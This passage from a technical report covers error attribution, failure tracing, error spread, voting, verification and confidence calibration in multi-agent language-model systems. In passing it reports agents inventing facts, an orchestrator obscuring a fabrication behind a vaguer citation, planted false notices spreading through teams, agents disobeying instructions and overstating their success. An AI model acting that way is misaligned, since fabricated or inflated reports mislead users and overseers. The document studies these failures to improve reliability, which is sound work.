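The orchestrator writes or edits every sentence of the report, so it can introduce an error into any of them, while many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. The order of the search also raises the orchestrator's share of the errors found, because when a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same claim, the search stops at the orchestrator's mistake before reaching the researcher's.

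AI-Q's error rates show how much the search order could matter. Suppose the orchestrator's and researcher's mistakes fell independently on 100 sentences of the report. A backward search would attribute errors in 31 sentences to the orchestrator and in 49 of the other 69 to the researcher, so the orchestrator's share would be 39%. A forward search would attribute errors in 71 sentences to the researcher and in 9 to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's share would be 11%.

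Even the backward search gives the orchestrator only 39% in this calculation, so the order can't fully explain the actual 84.7%. Most of the researcher's mistakes must not have reached the final report. The orchestrator may have ignored weak notes, or left out the unsupported detail when it shortened the notes.

The test also counts some earlier faults as the orchestrator's. If a researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the note, the test marks the orchestrator wrong for relying on uncited input. This can explain only a small part of the pattern, because 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations.

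Some early mistakes reached the report. In one case, AI-Q's search summary described US Space Force plans to share tracking data, although none of the retrieved pages mentioned them. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note. In another case, the researcher invented commands for scheduling computing capacity. The orchestrator turned them into a vaguer claim with the same citation, which made the invention harder to notice.

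### Two fixes, and the limits of the evidence

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original excerpts from the web pages. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Claims supported by their citations | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
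| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the gain.

The instruction reduced the orchestrator's share of final errors from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researcher's share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researcher's share rises automatically when the orchestrator makes fewer errors, so the increase doesn't mean that the researcher got worse. The instruction also cut missing citations from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation faults of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and uncited inputs made up more of its errors than before.

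The error rates and the tracing come from only 20 questions, all in English. The automatic verdict matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. People also disagreed on some of these sentences before a third person settled the label. The method tests whether the sources support a sentence, so it can't detect a false claim that the report copies correctly from an unreliable website.

### What kinds of failure are most common?

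Another way to study failures is to sort them by type. The best-known scheme is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). As Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *From Spark to Fire*, it draws on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions |
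| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent doesn't ask about something unclear |
| Checking the result | 24% | An agent approves a wrong output |

Less than 1% of the failures were cases of an agent withholding information. The true share may be higher, because a missing detail is hard to notice in a record unless the reader already knows it should be there.

These shares show how often each failure occurs, which can be a poor guide to the harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to runs by three models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Wrongly approving an output best distinguished the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 94% and 50%, so half of the successful runs reached the right result despite this failure.

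The shares also depend on how the systems work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of its failure types, including losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent has its own private context. Those teams have other problems, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

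### How accurately can a failure be traced?

To fix a failure, a developer needs to know which agent and which step caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours in total.

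The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. Choosing a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time, averaged the same way.

Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent missed *Demon Slayer* in the table, and the system answered five instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the second agent's misreading rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

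| Failures | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of three methods with GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | DeFA with GLM-5.2 (2026) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The newer model accounts for some of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues reran the older step-by-step method with GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When cases. The remaining gap is mostly in how precisely the methods locate the step. When GLM-5.2 read the whole record at once, it found the exact step only 17.9% of the time, but it came within three steps 68.5% of the time, close to DeFA's 71.7%. But many of these records have ten steps or fewer, so coming within three steps is not very informative.

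The high scores on Who&When Pro are a poor guide to performance on ordinary failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset consists of successful runs that failed after one error was planted in each. The faulty step is therefore known, but a planted error may stand out more than a natural one. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare the steps within each failed run. It found the exact step with the error in 90.9% of the 6,257 text cases in Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another dataset, TraceElephant.

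Natural failures may be harder because they often contain several mistakes. But the TraceElephant cases also have about 27 steps each, compared with about 6 in Who&When Pro, and the program had far fewer examples to learn from. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) explains that in longer records, an error may enter early and become visible much later, or a later step may correct it, so wrong content at one step doesn't prove that the failure began there.

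Imperfect tracing can still be useful. In the original Who&When study, GPT-4o often blamed the wrong agent in individual cases, but it correctly identified the agent most often at fault in one hand-built system. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a program that writes reusable instructions for agents. This raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the program's usual method.

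### When two parts could each have prevented the failure

Better tracing can't always show which component is responsible for an error. Suppose a specialist returns a wrong price in 10 of 100 cases and the orchestrator catches 4 of these errors, so 6 wrong answers reach the user. A specialist that made no mistakes would have prevented all 6, as would an orchestrator that caught every mistake. If a component's share of responsibility is the percentage of failures that fixing it would prevent, each has a 100% share, and the shares add up to 200%.

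A count that adds up to 100% needs a rule for choosing between the two. Who&When chooses the earliest decisive error, which here is the specialist's. Hirsch and colleagues search backward from the end, which can give the opposite result. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator repeated a researcher's claim about how to interpret certain financial models. The researcher had given no citation, so either part could have prevented the error. The backward search attributed it to the orchestrator, whereas choosing the earliest error would attribute it to the researcher.

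Even experts applying a fixed rule find these cases difficult. The three people who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, partly because several agents had often made mistakes and it wasn't clear which mistake was most serious. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can also disagree about the cause of a failure, even when given the same records and definitions. Who&When Pro allows for some of this ambiguity by accepting more than one answer in certain cases.

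A more direct test is to correct a suspected step and run the task again. *Dittany* (2026) describes one such method, called DoVer. A rerun can show that a correction would have been enough to prevent the failure, but if two different corrections both work, it doesn't determine which part was at fault. The developer can then choose the fix that takes less work or prevents more failures elsewhere.

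### How one error spreads

The parts of a system can also pass an error back and forth until most of them rely on it. Xie and colleagues model this in the same way as the spread of an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular false claim at round t. The model has two other quantities:

- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim from another agent whose message it reads.
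- δ is the correction rate, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round.

The probability in the next round is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it didn't and now picks it up from at least one other agent.

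While the claim is still rare, this rule is almost linear, and the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ.

Here A is a table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The spectral radius measures how strongly the connections can multiply an error from round to round.

With three agents, ρ depends on the layout. In a mesh, every agent reads the other two, so an error can double each round and ρ is 2. In a hub, two workers exchange messages only with an orchestrator. An error goes from the orchestrator to both workers and both send it back, so it doubles every two rounds and ρ is √2, about 1.41. In a one-way chain, an error stops at the last agent, so ρ is 0.

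Suppose β is 0.25 and δ is 0.4:

| Layout | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth per round, 1 − δ + βρ(A) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 | Error spreads |
| Hub | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Error dies out slowly |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Error dies out quickly |

If each agent in the mesh has a 1% chance of relying on the claim, the chance rises to about 1.1% in the next round.

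Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents by giving one agent a meaningless code word and recording which others repeated it over five rounds:

| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | ρ(A) | Agents with the code word at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The fitted curves were close to the observed ones, but this is a weak test because the researchers fitted two parameters to four data points for each layout. The low correction rates also mean little, since an agent has no basis for correcting a meaningless code word.

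The chain result shows a limit of the condition. When ρ is 0, an error can't keep multiplying, but it can still ruin the answer by passing once from each agent to the next. If each handoff in a four-agent chain passes an error on 92% of the time, an error by the first agent reaches the last 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

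They also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six real frameworks, two each arranged as chains, hubs and meshes. By the end, every agent relied on the notice in all the systems except one chain, where 89.2% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error. The error spread along the chains one agent at a time. In the hubs it spread to all the workers once the orchestrator had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three messages.

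In the hub systems, where the error started made a large difference:

| Framework | Spread from the orchestrator | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

An orchestrator can therefore contain a specialist's mistake, but its own mistake reaches every specialist it directs. The gap may overstate this protection, because a LangGraph worker runs only when the orchestrator calls it, so some of the planted errors may never have been triggered.

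These experiments used errors planted in an agent's instructions, which it has good reason to follow, so they don't show how often ordinary mistakes spread. They also don't measure how many tasks fail, and neither do Kim and colleagues' error amplification figures. But they do suggest that checking between the parts helps. In one chain, correcting the error at the second step left an average of 1.0 round of affected work, compared with 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at the sixth.

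## When do checking and voting remove errors?

Suppose an orchestrator asks three travel models whether a hotel offers free cancellation and goes with the majority. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

The models may fail together more often than this, for example because they all read the same outdated page. Anchan and Sen model this as a common shock. In a fraction ρ of cases, all the models share one outcome, right or wrong. In the rest, they are independent. With N models that each have error rate ε, the vote's error rate is

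E(N) = ρε + (1 − ρ) × P(more than half of N independent models are wrong).

If the models share one outcome in 30% of cases, the vote's error rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.8%, or about 5%. In those cases, the vote only repeats one model's answer, so they add 3 percentage points of error however many models vote.

| Models voting | Independent failures | 30% of cases share one outcome |
|---|---|---|
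| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The correlation between any two models' errors in the last column is 0.3. But this number doesn't determine how well voting works, because different patterns of failure can produce the same correlation. In each of these patterns, every model has a 10% error rate and the correlation is 0.3:

| Pattern of failure | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
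|---|---|---|
| All models share one outcome in 30% of cases | 5.0% | 3% |
| Each model is wrong 37% of the time on 27% of cases, and never on the rest | 8.4% | 0% |
| Each model is wrong just over half the time on 14% of cases, and 3% of the time on the rest | 7.5% | 14% |

In the last pattern, a vote among many models does worse than a single model because it gets every case wrong where most models tend to be wrong. Voting can do better on open-ended questions, where the wrong answers may differ and the right one can win with fewer than half the votes.

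### How often do language models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers were used as the key for grading others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

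Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
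| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of judges is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their vote was only slightly more accurate than a single judge was on average, and on 300 safety comparisons it was less accurate (68% against 71%).

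The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be. The panel of all eleven judges had the highest effective number, but a panel of just the three strongest did better.

Choosing models from different companies gave little protection against shared errors. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair.

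Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten forecasting agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. On questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, a model's repeated answers varied almost independently around that model's own average, so combining them cancels the variation. But the average was often wrong, and different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. The errors in two models' averages had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

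Lower correlation between voters doesn't always make the vote much more accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, which reduced the correlation by 0.175 but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### The right answer may be in the minority

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an orchestrator that always picked the right answer when a model gave it would have beaten both. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which made the mistake look like a consensus.

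If an orchestrator can only choose among its specialists' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the specialists get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, though the 95% interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

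Getting close to that ceiling can be hard. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 96.7%. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose one for each question. It chose the model with the best overall score every time, so it did no better than that model alone.

This ceiling applies only to choosing among existing answers. An orchestrator that runs a calculation or finds a new source can get a question right even if every specialist got it wrong.

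### A million steps without an error

Voting can work much better on the small steps of a task than on its final answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting this way to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that got 0.1% of moves wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

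The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and worked like this:

1. A new agent handles each move. It receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. The system collects answers from several such agents until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.
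3. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, which is more than 1/2, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. If the answers are independent, the vote gets one step right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k],

and all s steps right with probability

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

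For the 1,048,575 moves, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | 1% of answers wrong | 0.1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so a small increase in k can make up for a huge increase in length. The expected cost therefore grows in proportion to s × ln(s). The real system completed all the moves without an error.

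Splitting the puzzle this finely kept the cost of voting down. If each agent planned 10,000 moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all 10,000 moves matched. With 0.1% of moves wrong, the expected cost under the formulas would be more than 10,000 times higher, even if longer answers didn't raise the error rate per move.

Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly by making shared errors rarer. It greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they often occurred on the same moves. Even with these answers discarded, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

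This was possible partly because Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy that determines every move, so the agents never had to work out how to divide the task. The state is also small enough to hand off completely, since the next agent needs only the disks' positions and the previous move. Anchan and Sen point out that a task this long requires almost perfect handoffs. If each one had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing something essential, the whole run would succeed only about 0.003% of the time.

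Each step is also short and has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count matching votes. The researchers knew the right moves in advance, which let them measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before starting. A hotel search has few of these features. The orchestrator has to choose the steps as it goes, and a web page may contain details that only turn out to matter later.

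Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long plan, not whether they can make one.

### A verifier's two kinds of error

A vote compares several answers, while a verifier examines one answer and accepts or rejects it. It can miss a fault or raise a false alarm about a right answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the verifier catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the right ones:

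| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 (missed faults) | 80 | 100 |
| Right answers | 810 | 90 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Correct answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so more than half of the verifier's rejections are false alarms, even though it judges most answers correctly.

The final error rate also depends on what happens to the rejected answers. Suppose the specialist retries them and gets 10% wrong. The retry corrects 72 of the 80 rejected answers that were wrong but introduces errors in 9 of the 90 that were right, so the total number of wrong answers falls from 100 to 37.

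If the wrong answers were mostly on hard questions, the second attempts might fail in half of those 80 cases. That would leave 69 wrong answers, because the specialist can't always fix a fault even after it has been found.

A verifier may also miss a fault for the same reason the specialist made it. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the verifier's catch rate by the share of faults without a shared cause. If 30% of faults have a shared cause, the catch rate falls from 80% to 56%. If second attempts fail 10% of the time, about 59 answers would then be wrong instead of 37.

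Using a different type of verifier may not avoid this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of judging model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

False alarms can be a serious problem. The early version of Kaynar and colleagues' fabrication monitor rejected almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

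### When does discussion lower accuracy?

Agents can also check each other by discussing their answers. Discussion can correct wrong answers, but it can also persuade an agent to give up a right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, whose audit found that teams usually did no better than votes or other strong single-agent baselines, works out when the harm outweighs the benefit. Let a be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. If p is the agents' average accuracy, one round changes it by

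(1 − p)a − pb.

This is negative, meaning discussion lowers accuracy, when p is above the conformity threshold

p* = a / (a + b).

Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones (b), so the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%. Discussion can therefore hurt accurate agents even when a wrong answer is more likely to be corrected than a right one is to be lost, because these agents have many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

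A verifier can raise the threshold by blocking harmful changes. If it accepts 80% of the corrections and 10% of the harmful changes, a falls to 24% and b to 1%, so the threshold rises to 96%. The agents that started at 90% accuracy now improve to 91.5%.

This model assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and don't depend on how many other agents are right. In practice, an agent may be more likely to change its answer if all the others disagree with it. The model also describes the average agent, not the result of a final vote.

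Discussion can also make agreement less informative. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of llama3.1:8b on academic questions, five agents all agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after a debate, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers from the same model. The debate was about as accurate as a vote that used a similar number of tokens, but an orchestrator that treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would accept more wrong answers after the debate.

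### When does combining outputs add ability?

An orchestrator can also merge several outputs into a new one instead of choosing among them. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when merging gives a result that no single prompt to the same model could produce. They describe an output by how much it has of each characteristic, such as the share of a reading list on each topic. In their setup, the model can't produce some combinations, and the developer can describe the goal only in broad terms.

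They prove that merging adds ability only if it does at least one of the following:

- **Feasibility expansion** produces a combination that the model can't produce by itself. For example, every reading list might contain some irrelevant papers, but two lists might contain different ones. Keeping only the papers on both lists would remove them.
- **Support expansion** brings together characteristics that are missing from individual outputs, as when two lists on different topics form one broad list.
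- **Binding-set contraction** starts with outputs at the limit of what the model can do and produces one that is within that limit. An example is a model that can include unwanted topics only up to the amount of the wanted one. Two lists at that limit with different unwanted topics could have only the wanted topic in common.

Feasibility expansion is always enough to add ability. Without it, every individual output must differ from the merged one in at least one of the other two ways, but that is not always enough. The exact condition is that some change using less of the model's budget is possible from the merged output but ruled out by a sufficient margin from every individual output.

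Keeping only what several outputs have in common therefore adds nothing if the model can already produce every combination. Adding outputs together can still help such a model if the prompts are too broad.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried to get GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to produce a reading list that covered complexity theory and macroeconomics about equally. At first, the prompts could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Merging two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest single prompt gave 74% and 0%. When the prompt could name the two narrower topics, a single call gave 52% and 51% (some papers counted towards both). A better prompt could therefore replace merging in this case.

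The theory covers which outputs a developer can obtain, not how often they are correct. Keeping only the papers on both lists would remove a made-up reference that appears on one list, but not one that appears on both.

### An exact check on the work of 10,000 agents

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, running on a model it had not released, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that the programming language Lean confirmed the proof. A Lean proof spells out every step so that a program can check it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check because OpenAI published the files.

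An exact check can make a large team much more useful. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Only about ten agents would succeed, so a vote could easily miss their proofs, but a program could find them by checking every attempt.

The real agents didn't work independently. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, they sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. They found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

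The check alone can't explain the success, because an agent first had to find a proof. OpenAI also ran its agents on the other open Millennium Prize problems, where Lean could also check a proof, but it announced a solution to only this one. The model's strength, the number of agents and the amount of computation probably all mattered, but we can't separate their effects from this one result.

Earlier mathematical work may have mattered too. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with an approach to making the equations blow up. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used it with Anthropic's models to prove a similar result for the simpler Euler equations in August, and also checked their proof in Lean. How much OpenAI's result owes to their work is disputed.

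## Can a system tell how likely its own answer is to be wrong?

Most requests have no exact check like the one for a formal proof. The system then has to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong and use the estimate to decide whether to reply, look further or ask a person. In the Lisbon example, the doubt could concern several things:

| Doubt about | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
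| The request | The traveller may not want taxes to count toward the $600 limit | Ask the traveller |
| The evidence | The booking page may be out of date | Check another source |
| A single step | The travel model may have read the price of a different room | Repeat the step |
| The final answer | The hotel may fail one of the conditions | Check the reply before sending it |

One confidence figure for the whole reply combines all of these, so it can't show which response would help.

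### Five signals and their costs

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. This method works with any model, but the stated confidence tends to be too high, and web search can raise it further even when the answer is wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

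A second signal is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote the answer. These probabilities depend partly on wording, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one price might still split it between "€170 a night" and "170 euros per night".

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem, and disagreement between the groups indicates uncertainty. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will show no disagreement.

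The other two signals need training examples with known outcomes. A classifier can learn to predict errors from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Another can learn from the whole record of a task, including how the token probabilities changed from step to step.

| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost when in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | About one line of text per estimate |
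| Token probabilities | A model that reveals them | Almost none |
| Disagreement between samples | A way to tell which answers mean the same | One full generation per sample |
| Classifier on internal states | Access to the model's internals, and graded answers | Almost none |
| Features of the whole record | Token probabilities for every step, and graded runs | Very little |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that sampling takes a lot of computation on long tasks. Ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations. Repeating a step may also be impossible if it sends an email or deletes a file.

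### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. For calibration, the usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

AUROC measures how well a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence scores give 0.5 on average.

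Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

Model A, like the earlier specialist that gave every answer 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers to check. Model B is badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. But an orchestrator that checks every answer below 90% confidence will find all four of B's mistakes without checking any right answers.

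Model B's problem is also easier to fix. Recalibration uses graded answers to replace each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. This can correct B's numbers, but it can't help A, because answers that had the same score before recalibration still share a score afterward.

### Deciding which answers a person should review

The two measures also disagreed in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, November 2026). Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage it could read, and got 81% right. Alves and Vermeersch then scored every answer with several methods. A system could automatically accept answers that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The last column shows the share it could accept while keeping the accepted answers at least 95% accurate.

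| Score | ECE | AUROC | Accepted automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Best classifier using only the text | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Separate model built for making decisions | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

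The three methods with the lowest calibration error were almost useless for this purpose. Stated confidence took only eight values across all the answers, and most were close to the model's average accuracy.

The best classifier is very simple. It takes 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the answer, rescales them into a list z, and calculates

confidence = σ(w·z + b),

where w and b are learned from graded answers and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Recalibration reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its ranking.

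For every 1,000 answers, this classifier would let through about 620, of which about 30 would be wrong. It would send the other 380 to human reviewers, and about 160 of those would be wrong. Reviewers would therefore spend more of their time on wrong answers than if they checked answers at random.

The advantage shrank on six sets of questions that the classifier had not been trained on. Gemma got 65% of these questions right. Even with a threshold chosen using the new answers, the classifier could accept only 20.7% of them while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct. No other method could accept more than 0.4%. A system that kept its old threshold would miss its accuracy target without warning.

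The study tested only one small model, so its poor results for stated confidence and self-judgement may not apply to stronger models. It also covers single answers, while an orchestrator usually has to judge the result of many steps.

### Why step-by-step confidence doesn't multiply

If an agent is 90% confident in each of ten steps, multiplying those confidences gives a 35% chance of completing the task. As with failure rates, multiplying assumes that the steps are independent, so the result can be wrong even if each 90% estimate is perfectly calibrated.

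Suppose two steps both rely on a booking page that is up to date half the time. When it is, both steps succeed, and otherwise both fail. A confidence of 50% in each step is correct, and multiplying gives 25%, but the steps succeed together 50% of the time. If each step instead succeeded only when the other failed, they would never succeed together. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

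where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of 1 gives 50% here, and a correlation of −1 gives zero. Multiplication works if each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. In the first case, this gives 0.5 × 1 = 50%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. A built-in planner calculates the distance to the goal, and a step counts as correct if it doesn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49.0% chance of getting them all right, but the model actually did so 62.2% of the time.

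Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product too high. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps but is right only 90% of the time, the product is 60% instead of 35%. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 when the researchers multiplied the confidences.

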